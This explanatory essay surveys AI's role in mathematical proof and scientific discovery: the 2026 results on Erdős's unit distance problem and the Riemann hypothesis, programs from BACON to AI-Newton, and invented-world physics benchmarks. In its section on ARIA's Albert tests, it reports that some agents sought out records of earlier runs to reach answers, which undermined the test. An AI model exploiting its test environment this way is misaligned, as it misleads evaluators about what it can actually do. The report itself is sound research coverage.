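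The developers had to change how the program counted the score. Under the usual human rules, the score is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. People manage because both players can see whose territory is whose. The program needed a rule that works for any position, so the developers replaced this shared understanding with an exact definition.

The method depended on this exactness. The program could always determine which moves were legal. The simulator reproduced the game perfectly, so a line of play that won in the search would also win on a real board. Every game had a clear winner, so the training procedure got a correct result millions of times without human judgment.

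### Mathematics starts from the literature

Like Go, mathematics has exact rules, and a reader or a program can check whether a proof follows them. But it has no simple equivalent of winning a game. A failed proof may be one step from success or hopeless, and often nobody can tell which. A Go player has at most 362 options at each turn, including passing, while a mathematician can introduce any definition. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered human knowledge of Go from the rules alone, but the AI systems that produced the major mathematical results of 2026 were language models that had been trained on mathematicians' writing and extended what was already known.

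These results came soon after much smaller ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in several areas of mathematics. It improved slightly on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36, and fell short for the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The breadth was still impressive, because no single person is an expert in all those areas.

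### Two conjectures and their counterexamples

The first famous problem to be resolved was Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Shrinking the grid until some longer distance between points equals one unit can give more pairs. If neighbouring points are 1/√65 apart, each point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance one, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². That makes about 8n pairs.

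Erdős reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, for some constant C, by choosing a better distance for each size of grid. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that nobody could do substantially better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of n. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, so the gain becomes large only when n is much larger.

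Erdős's grids are closely related to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries, and used theorems from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these theorems well but were surprised that they had anything to do with points on a plane.

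OpenAI had given a collection of Erdős's problems to a general-purpose model, rather than building a system for this one. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it. The model's contribution was to connect tools that people had developed to a question that people had posed. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, noted that the model had used highly non-trivial human mathematics, but thought that no human should get credit for the solution. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called it the first result by an autonomous AI that he found exciting in itself. However, because OpenAI tried many problems and announced a success, it is hard to infer how often the model succeeds.

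The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use a polynomial to compute each coordinate of a point's new position. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near a given point. If this number is the same everywhere and is not zero, the map never squashes anything flat, and according to the conjecture, another polynomial map must undo it. By July 2026, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample, which makes the conjecture false in three or more dimensions.

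Anyone with algebra software can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. They can multiply out the determinant to see that it is constant, then confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. There are far too many candidates to go through one by one, so finding it required some idea of where to look.

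### The Riemann hypothesis and proof by machine

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, but irregularly. A standard formula for counting them, the logarithmic integral, gives about 130 too many below one million, where there are 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that when primes are counted up to some number, this error never grows much faster than that number's square root. Riemann himself stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the primes. He proposed that all the zeros of this function that affect the count lie on a single line.

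In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude, building on decades of human work, had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. In October OpenAI's system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros all stay at least some fixed distance from where they would cause the largest errors in estimates of the number of primes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through that proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

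The best evidence of who did what is Alpöge's statement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge says he had the two of them combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and he found the right situation for trying the same thing on the real problem. Then Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, to deal with primes up to a size X, Claude proposed repeating a construction called a theta lift about √X times, an idea Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He works for the company that makes Claude, but he had no obvious reason to play down his own part in solving the best-known problem in his field.

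OpenAI worked differently in October, when it released hundreds of results at once. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) gives the number as 377, most of them from a single prompt, whereas *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts. The system needed little guidance on most of those problems. On the Riemann hypothesis, an expert worked with the model for months, and Quanta Magazine judged that his expertise seems to have been necessary. Some of that expertise is probably tacit, such as a sense of which simplified problem resembles the real one.

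Alpöge released the argument as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs, instead of an ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. Each step in Lean must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks every step, and the check fails if there is a gap, even one that a human reader might overlook.

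Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof. They had to establish four things:

- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had already examined it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
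- The code proves that statement and no other. Two separate tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Only the statement's meaning depends on human judgement, and the statement is short. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, similarly notes that with machine checking, people must still make sure that the formal theorem is the one they wanted. The proof is correct, and Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a second kernel separately checked the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on and found no errors.

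Understanding the proof is slower. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take the announcement seriously, because Alpöge's outline made no sense to people in the field. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of its original length. Rubinstein has been writing a guide with the help of three AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims that it did not yet prove. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for Thorne's talk on the proof.

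Kepler had a correct law but the wrong explanation for it, while mathematicians had a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis before almost anyone could explain it. If science means knowing which statements are true, AI did the job in November, but people are still working to understand why the hypothesis is true. Thomas Bloom, who wrote about the unit distance result for its companion paper, asks of any AI proof whether it has taught us something new about the problem. For unit distances, he answered "a moderated yes".

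Proof checkers also cannot show where an idea came from, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it. This makes it hard to measure how much of the work AI did. In September OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins had already spread among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

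Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns many-dimensional relatives of cubes and pyramids. The conjecture was that the number of edges one must walk along to get from one corner to another never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of flat sides. A cube in d dimensions, for example, has 2^d corners but only 2d flat sides, and d edges are always enough. No single shape can refute the conjecture, since one can always choose a larger power. The disproof therefore needs an endless family of shapes and an argument covering all of them, which makes it harder to check than the Jacobian counterexample. Gil Kalai reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (November 2026) that the disproof passed verification in Lean.

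The question matters in practice because the simplex method, a standard way to plan things like deliveries and factory output, moves from corner to corner. On the same day, OpenAI released an efficient method for solving these planning problems in a number of steps that does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), Sophie Huiberts calls these the two big open problems in optimization.

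### The search for high-rank elliptic curves

A reliable check does not guarantee that AI will answer the question people care about. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution in fractions is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, which is another solution. Repeating such steps gives infinitely many solutions, and on this curve every solution in fractions comes from the first one. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting solutions it needs, so this curve has rank 1.

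Nobody knows whether the rank has an upper limit. Between August and November 2026, searches that used AI raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). That is fast progress, but the searches relied on a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The main question remains open, and even reaching rank 50 would not settle it, because finding more examples cannot prove that there is no limit. The problem still seems to need a new idea.

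One can read too much into this, because the unit distance problem also seemed to need a new idea until a model produced one. Something similar may happen here.

### From proofs to measurements

In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, draws the broadest conclusion from the Riemann proof. He argues that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested. He also responds to the suspicion that AI companies have been choosing famous problems that suit their models. People had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long before a model proved it, so nobody chose it after the fact.

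The speed also surprised forecasters. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one in about 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many of them rarely update their forecasts, but their real expectations were still much later than 2026. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about what AI will fail to prove next.

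Success in Go and mathematics is weaker evidence about biology, and about forecasts of a century of progress in a decade. "Anything one can definitely test" covers both a proof and a drug, but testing a proof takes hours of computing and testing a drug takes years of trials. OpenAI argues that a model which can sustain a long argument, connect distant fields and produce work that survives expert scrutiny will also be useful in biology, physics and medicine. That seems right for the work done at a desk. But a proof is finished once it has survived scrutiny, whereas a hypothesis about a disease can survive the same scrutiny and still turn out to be false when tested in patients.

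Simulators could help, and already do in some fields. But a simulated cell contains only what its programmers know or guess about cells. A system that practised on it for a million rounds, as AlphaGo Zero practised Go, would learn the simulation very well, including its mistakes. Go and mathematics have no such gap between the model and the real thing.

The number of attempts also matters. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been an experiment lasting one day, a laboratory running a thousand at a time would have needed more than thirteen years. Language models that start from the literature should need far fewer attempts, because people have already made many of them and written down the results. How many fewer depends on how well AI chooses experiments, which is r in the extended formula. Results in mathematics provide little evidence about r, because testing a bad idea there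 takes some computing time but doesn't ruin materials such as cell cultures.

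## Programs that search for physical laws in data

Physicists have to infer laws from measurements, whereas Go and mathematics start with exact rules. Since the 1970s, programmers have tried to automate this inference. The best-known early attempt is BACON, a series of programs by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues that rediscovered laws including Kepler's third.

### How BACON found Kepler's law

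BACON starts with a table of numbers and adds columns to it. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give three rules for any two columns X and Y:

- If X rises as Y rises, add a column for the ratio X/Y.
- If X rises as Y falls, add a column for the product XY.
- If the values in a column are nearly constant, propose as a law that they always are.

BACON treats a new column like a measured one, so it can apply the rules again to its own results. The table below shows this for five planets. The distances D, in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, are the ones Kepler used in 1618, as Heeffer lists them in *Models of Scientific Discovery*. The periods P are modern values in years.

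| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.388 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.006 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.003 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.200 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 0.999 |

D and P rise together, so BACON adds a column for D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. That column rises while D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets D³/P². These values differ from 1 by less than 1 percent, and BACON proposes that D³/P² is constant, which is Kepler's law.

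Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt the program and report that its simplest version runs in about 0.03 seconds. Kepler had worked on Brahe's observations for seventeen years when he found the law. But people can also find it quickly if they are given the right two variables. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* describes an experiment in which 14 people received the planets' distances and periods without knowing what the numbers were. Four of them found the law in a laboratory session, and a fifth came very close. Finding the formula was therefore probably a small part of Kepler's work.

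### What people had supplied

The programmers had chosen the two columns, left out the planets' size, colour and brightness, and given BACON distances instead of angles.

BACON's designers also supplied invented data for its first version. The three planets had distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, which fit Kepler's third law perfectly. Heeffer notes that a simple quadratic formula, P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 0.6, also fits all three. A fourth planet at distance 16 would distinguish the two, since Kepler's law gives it a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69. BACON never tested the quadratic because its rules only form products and ratios. Its success therefore depended partly on its designers having guessed well what form laws take.

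A later version used realistic figures, but instead of each planet's period it received the angle the planet moves through per day as seen from the Sun. Astronomers cannot measure that angle directly from Earth, and Heeffer found no table of such angles in Kepler's book.

Real measurements also contain errors, so someone has to decide how much a value can vary and still count as constant. In lecture notes from the University of Auckland's *Discovering Qualitative and Quantitative Laws*, BACON's values of D³/P² for four moons of Jupiter range from 51.06 to 58.15. BACON can treat these as constant only if its user allows an error of about 7 percent. Langley's group thought that loose tolerances might explain some historical mistakes, including Kepler's wrong rule of 1596, which scientists dropped once they insisted on a closer fit.

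A worse problem arises when data have been smoothed to fit a regular pattern, as Ptolemy's figures for refraction evidently were. Light bends when it passes from air into water, and the correct law relates the sines of the angles in air and water. For centuries the standard figures were Ptolemy's, from the second century. Heeffer found that they exactly fit a different formula, in which the angle in water is (33i − i²)/4 degrees, where i is the angle in air in tens of degrees. For light arriving at 80 degrees, this gives 50 degrees, as in Ptolemy's table, while the true angle is about 48. A program searching this table for the best formula would have found the smoothing rule and reported a perfect fit.

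Kepler used a medieval version of the table, noticed that its steps changed too evenly, and concluded that its author had adjusted the figures. To do this he needed a view about how measurements go wrong and how people tidy them up, which is closer to common sense than to curve fitting. He still did not find the law of refraction. He tried and rejected eleven ratios of lengths in a diagram of the light's path, and others found the law within a few decades.

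Besides combining columns of data, BACON could, in a modest way, form concepts that the data did not contain. In experiments that mix two liquids at different temperatures, the result depends on which liquids they are, but the data identified them only by name. BACON gave each liquid a number that made the results fit, 1 for water and 0.0332 for mercury, and then found that the same numbers worked in new combinations. It had rediscovered specific heat, which measures how much heat a substance needs to warm up.

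Langley and Zytkow acknowledged that BACON followed a fixed plan of experiments, which it could not change in response to unexpected results, and that it had no good way to find where a law stops holding. Zytkow's program FAHRENHEIT improved on the second point. It raised a temperature in increasingly large steps until the law failed, then repeatedly halved the range between the last temperature where the law held and the first where it failed until it had located the limit.

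### From BACON to AI Feynman and AI-Newton

BACON was an early form of symbolic regression, the automatic search for a formula that fits a table of measurements. With 15 symbols to choose from, there are nearly 600 billion strings of ten symbols. Most are not valid formulas, but there are still far too many valid ones, so a program needs some way to avoid trying them all.

AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, relies on features that physical laws tend to share. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, follow it through the law of gravity. The program receives a table with the force between two objects and nine other columns: the two masses, the three coordinates of each object, and Newton's constant G. It also receives the units of each column. It then proceeds roughly as follows:

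1. It uses the units to combine columns into fewer, unit-free quantities, since a formula cannot add kilograms to metres.
2. It trains a neural network to imitate the unknown formula, and uses the network to test for symmetries. If moving both objects by the same amount leaves the force unchanged, only the differences between their coordinates matter, and three columns disappear.
3. It looks for a way to split the formula into factors that it can solve separately.
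4. It fits simple polynomials to the pieces and puts the results together.

Udrescu and Tegmark tested the program on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It found all of them, while the best earlier program, Eureqa, found 71.

Battleday and Gershman object that the data table given to AI Feynman already contains most of the discovery. Newton had to arrive at the idea that one constant governs both apples and moons, and that nothing else about the objects matters, whereas AI Feynman gets G as a column. Physicists also based its shortcuts on what the known laws have in common, so the shortcuts may not help with a law of an unfamiliar kind.

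More computing power doesn't always help either. Miller and Banerjee compared their rebuilt BACON with PySR, a modern symbolic regression program, on 27 measurements of an electric circuit. When the data contained any noise, BACON found the right form of Ohm's law but PySR didn't. PySR did better on larger and more complicated tables. Each program works well on the sort of problem it was designed for.

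A formula for the planets' motion also doesn't explain why they move that way. The program AI-Noether addresses part of this problem by working backwards from a law to the premises missing from its derivation. In *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems and Canonical Knowledge* (2025), it received Kepler's third law for two bodies and some of the premises needed to derive it. When the missing premises were the law of gravity and the statement that gravity holds the planet in its orbit, the program returned one equation that combines them. It succeeded for four of the six pairs of missing premises tested, but only one of the four sets of three. So it can fill a gap in an explanation when people have provided the rest.

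AI-Newton, which physicists at Peking University described in 2025, is meant to supply more of the explanation itself. BACON and AI Feynman look for one formula in one table, whereas AI-Newton looks for laws that hold across 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes. It starts from positions and times and builds concepts such as velocity and mass, which it stores and reuses. When a law from one experiment fails in another, it tries to extend the law instead of starting again. For example, the energy of motion stays constant for a ball rolling freely but not for a ball on a spring. Adding a term for how far the spring has stretched gives a total that is constant in both cases. In this way AI-Newton found Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravity.

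This answers part of the complaint about BACON, because the program formed most of the concepts itself. But researchers chose the 46 experiments, and they used the balls, springs and slopes that a physics teacher would choose to lead a class to Newton's laws.

### Solving a problem and posing one

Battleday and Gershman call the search for a formula the "easy problem" of science, though they grant that it can be very hard. In this problem, someone has already specified the inputs, the desired outputs, and how to score the result. The "hard problem" is to define the task in the first place. A scientist has to decide which phenomena a theory should cover and which constraints it must satisfy, and often has to revise both decisions when the work goes badly.

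In the 1980s a program called STAHLp "discovered" oxygen from two statements: the old theory that mercury consists of its ash and a fiery substance called phlogiston, and Joseph Priestley's finding that the ash consists of mercury and a gas. Together they imply that the ash contains itself, and STAHLp removed the contradiction by adding oxygen to the first statement. Antoine Lavoisier had a much messier task. Most chemists on the European continent did not think that air took part in chemical reactions, so they did not weigh it, and their total weights did not balance. Lavoisier first had to decide that air was relevant. He also had to deal with dozens of other observations, some of them misleading, that STAHLp's input left out.

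The same division of labour appears in the protein program AlphaFold2. Biologists had wanted to know how a chain of amino acids folds, step by step. AlphaFold2's human developers chose to predict only the final shape, for which they had a great deal of data. Battleday and Gershman think this choice was part of the project's genius.

Thomas Wolf's worry about excellent students who never question the textbook is closely related. The line between the two problems is less sharp than Battleday and Gershman suggest. Choosing which experiment to run next looks like part of the hard problem, and programs have done some of this since FAHRENHEIT. People, too, usually build on earlier work when they pose problems. Kepler inherited Brahe's observations and Copernicus's arrangement of the planets, and it was not a long step from those to asking how the planets' distances and periods are related.

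Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that human astronomy went from predicting patterns, as the Maya did, to formulas like Kepler's, and then to theories based on principles, like Newton's. They think AI in physics has been going the other way. BACON and its successors produced formulas, while the most celebrated recent systems, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, make excellent predictions without producing a formula. They attribute this to what developers find rewarding, not to any law of technology. Their table of discoveries has only a question mark in the space for a new mathematical framework invented by AI.

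### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a system that predicts well enough has also learned the underlying law in its parameters. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Given the first part of a path, it predicted the rest very accurately.

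They then trained it a little further on a different task, predicting the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives from the two masses and the distance. A model that had been using the law to predict orbits should need only a few examples to learn the new task, but this one did badly. When the researchers ran symbolic regression on its predicted forces, they got meaningless combinations of sines and other functions instead of Newton's law, and a different combination for each sample of solar systems.

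The likely explanation is that a planet's path is very regular, so a model can predict the rest of it without representing force. Kepler could predict where Mars would be without knowing about gravity. Vafa and colleagues conclude that their model had learned shortcuts for particular tasks.

The model's main training included only positions, and nothing in it required the model to represent forces in a way that a little extra training could reach. This supports Vafa's point, because people who hope that prediction alone will lead to understanding are hoping that a model trained this way will represent forces anyway. The result is less informative about language models, whose training data included thousands of textbooks containing Newton's law and which can state it on request. It is difficult to find out whether they could have worked out the law without being given it.

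### Zhang's three invented worlds

Since the real laws are in the training data, some researchers make up new ones. In July, Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three worlds where ordinary physics gives wrong answers. Each trial has four stages:

1. Induction. The model reads 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and proposes rules that explain them.
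2. Formulation. It rewrites its rules so that somebody else could apply them, with definitions and limits.
3. Prediction. It uses the rewritten rules to predict what happens in five new situations.
4. Review. It looks back over its own work for mistakes.

Each stage starts a new session, which carries over only the model's earlier written answers. At the first stage, the model must not use certain words, such as "acceleration" and "gravity", even to say that they do not apply. To pass a trial, it must complete the first three stages without a failure. In the first two worlds, its set of rules must also be economical and well connected. Zhang scores the review separately.

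In the simplest world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv), not mass times acceleration (F = ma) as it does in ours. The text given to the model describes how objects move in this world but never states the formula. For example, it describes a block that moves at full speed as soon as a steady pull begins and stops as soon as the pull ends.

One prediction concerns how far a pushed block travels. Suppose a push of 6 units acts on a block of mass 2. Under the invented law, F = mv, the block moves at a steady 3 metres per second, so it covers 30 metres in ten seconds and 60 metres in twenty. Under the ordinary law, F = ma, it gains 3 metres per second every second, so it covers ½ × 3 × 10² = 150 metres in ten seconds and 600 metres in twenty. A model that applies the invented law should therefore predict that doubling the time doubles the distance, while one that reverts to ordinary physics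 will predict that the distance quadruples.

The second world is Aristotle's, where heavier things fall faster, smoke rises because its natural place is up, and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. This theory appears many times in models' training data, nearly always described as wrong. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1 percent a second, including the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a sealed cup, the spin of a top and the radius of an orbit.

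| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Trials passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The models fell back on ordinary physics in several ways. In the F = mv world, Zhang found that Gemini put F = ma back into its rules in four of five trials. In Aristotle's world, Claude once described bodies as "denser", although the test had banned the concept of density, and wrote of bodies speeding up, which no observation mentioned. In Decay World the models always predicted the right direction of change, but 23 of their 60 numerical answers were the wrong size. Most often they had assumed that energy, rather than the size of the movement, shrank by 1 percent a second. A pendulum's swing is proportional to the square root of its energy, so on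 that assumption a swing of 10 degrees would shrink to 8.6 degrees after 30 seconds. The right answer is 10 × 0.99³⁰, or 7.4 degrees. The observations ruled the assumption out, because they included a spring whose movement shrank from 10 centimetres to 3.7 in 100 seconds. If energy had shrunk by 1 percent a second, the movement would still have been about 6 centimetres.

The models also often failed to detect their own mistakes. In 22 of the 30 trials with at least one failure in the first three stages, the model reported no error in its review.

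These pass rates probably understate what the models could do. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five F = mv trials but failed three because its rules were repetitive or badly connected. Judged on physics alone, the models passed 9 of 15 trials. In three of the four F = mv trials where Gemini's rules were faulty, its predictions were still correct, which would be surprising if it were really using F = ma.

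Aristotle's world has a different flaw. One required answer does not follow from the twelve observations. The question is what a feather does in a chamber with no air, and the required answer is that such a chamber cannot exist. Aristotle believed this, so a model could probably give the answer only by recognising the theory as his and reciting it.

Decay World isn't entirely consistent. Zhang keeps ordinary gravity, under which a marble moves faster on a smaller circular orbit, but under Decay World's rule the marble's speed should fall along with its radius. A model that tried to reconcile the two could reasonably arrive at a number that Zhang marks wrong. This affects the orbit question but not the pendulum, the cup or the top, so the slide towards energy is real even if 0 of 15 is too harsh a score.

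As Zhang says, five trials per model are also too few to rank them. The scoring needed a lot of human help because the two language models acting as judges disagreed often enough in every world to require a human check. In Decay World, one of the judges sometimes reported banned words that were not in the answer.

### Albert and the choice of experiments

In June 2026, Rowstron and Chadha of ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, described Albert, a set of agents with separate jobs, in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* Unlike Zhang's models, which were given their observations, Albert's agents have to make their own. One agent explores a simulated world with a few instruments. A second then proposes hypotheses and ways of testing them, a third picks one, and a fourth carries out the experiment. The last three steps repeat until the agent in charge submits a theory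 or 24 hours have passed.

Rowstron and Chadha test AI models on five invented worlds, which cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five hidden rules that do not hold on Earth, and the rules are kept secret so that they do not end up in training data. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world of cause and effect, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three out of five in ecology, physics or genetics. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

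The scoring is generous. Each figure is the best of three runs, and false rules aren't penalized, so a system that submits three true rules and two invented ones scores the same as one that submits only the three true ones. Still, finding all five rules of an unfamiliar chemistry by experiment is more than BACON or AI Feynman could do, because the system had to choose which measurements to make.

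Some agents also looked for records of earlier runs and tried to use them. Rowstron and Chadha do not regard this as cheating, because looking up past results is a sensible way to find an answer. But it spoils a test of discovery, so they had to isolate each run from the others.

A second experiment is relevant to r, the factor in the bottleneck formula for how many experiments good choices can save. Albert had to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients from noisy measurements, and each experiment after the first 15 lowered its score. When the models could write their own programs to help, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments, while GPT-5.4 used about 35. At one experiment a day, those would take about five months and five weeks. GPT-5.4 tended to write short programs that tested a few promising mixtures, while the Gemini models often built elaborate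 searches that ran out of time.

*NewtonBench*, by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. It contains 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, with familiar laws altered so that a model cannot simply recall them. The model has to choose its own experiments on a simulated system. The best of the eleven models tested could often find simple altered laws, but their success dropped sharply when the systems were more complicated or the measurements contained even a little noise. Letting the stronger models write programs sometimes worsened their results, because they settled too early on a formula that fitted fairly well, much as Kepler did in 1596 with his geometric model of the planets' orbits.

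All these tests used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. The proofs of autumn 2026 came from later systems, and scores on Albert were already climbing quickly, so newer models may not fail in simple worlds. Harder worlds are difficult to write. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the web version of the Albert report, also warns that if language models help to design the worlds, the hidden rules may be the kind that language models guess easily.

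## Language models confined to the past, and the Einstein test

Researchers can use an invented world to test a model on a law it has not read about. They can also ask a vintage language model to make a discovery that scientists made after its training data ends. The best-known proposal for this second kind of test concerns Albert Einstein.

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed training an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he called this the Einstein test and meant success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. 虎嗅网's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026) discusses another version from Hassabis, in which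 the system's knowledge stops in 1901 and it has to come up with special relativity, the theory of space and time that Einstein published in 1905.

A more formal version, from a group of researchers in medicine and computer science, works roughly like this:

1. The developers submit their system's design and training method.
2. Experts pick a historical breakthrough that the developers do not know in advance, and assemble a training set of what people knew before it.
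3. The experts describe the problems that scientists faced at the time, without pointing to the clues that turned out to matter.
4. The system can ask for experiments. If scientists of the period could have done them, the experts supply the results. If not, the system can design its own approach, and the experts have to see that somebody carries it out.
5. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

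Keeping the breakthrough secret stops developers from building in hints. It also makes the test expensive, because each breakthrough has its own cutoff and needs a newly trained model.

### What Einstein had to go on

Special relativity began with a puzzle about light. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light was a wave in an invisible substance called the ether, much as sound is a wave in air. The Earth travels round the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so they expected the measured speed of light to depend slightly on its direction. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this effect by sending two halves of a light beam along perpendicular paths, and did not find it.

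Many physicists, including Michelson, continued to believe in the ether and supposed that something was hiding its effects. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes the most prominent proposal, by Hendrik Lorentz, that objects shrink in the direction of their motion by just enough to cancel the signal. The shrinking factor is √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light, so a metre rule moving with the Earth would shrink by about five billionths of a metre. Einstein got the same factor without an ether by assuming that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone moving at a steady speed. It follows that moving clocks run slow, so there is no single time that everybody shares. Lorentz and Einstein largely agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about what it described.

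General relativity had even less evidence behind it. In Newton's physics, an object has an inertial mass, mᵢ, which measures how hard it is to accelerate, and a gravitational mass, m_g, which measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling object therefore accelerates at (m_g/mᵢ) × g. Everything falls at the same rate only if the two masses are always equal, and Newton's theory doesn't explain why they should be. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) says that Newton confirmed they are equal to one part in a thousand, and that Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to one part in a billion.

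In 1907 Einstein had an idea that would explain this. If a rocket in deep space accelerated a closed box upwards at 9.8 metres per second every second, and a physicist inside let go of a hammer and a feather, the two would seem to fall side by side. Nothing would be pulling on either of them, but the floor would be rushing up to meet both. The equivalence principle says that no experiment in a small enough box can distinguish this from gravity. If so, the hammer and the feather fall together in an airless room on Earth for the same reason, and the two masses are equal because they are the same thing.

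The principle also implies that gravity bends light. A beam that crosses the accelerating box hits the far wall slightly too low because the box gains speed while the light is crossing, so the same must happen under gravity. In a box three metres wide on Earth, the beam would drop about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, which is less than the width of a proton and too small for anyone to notice by accident.

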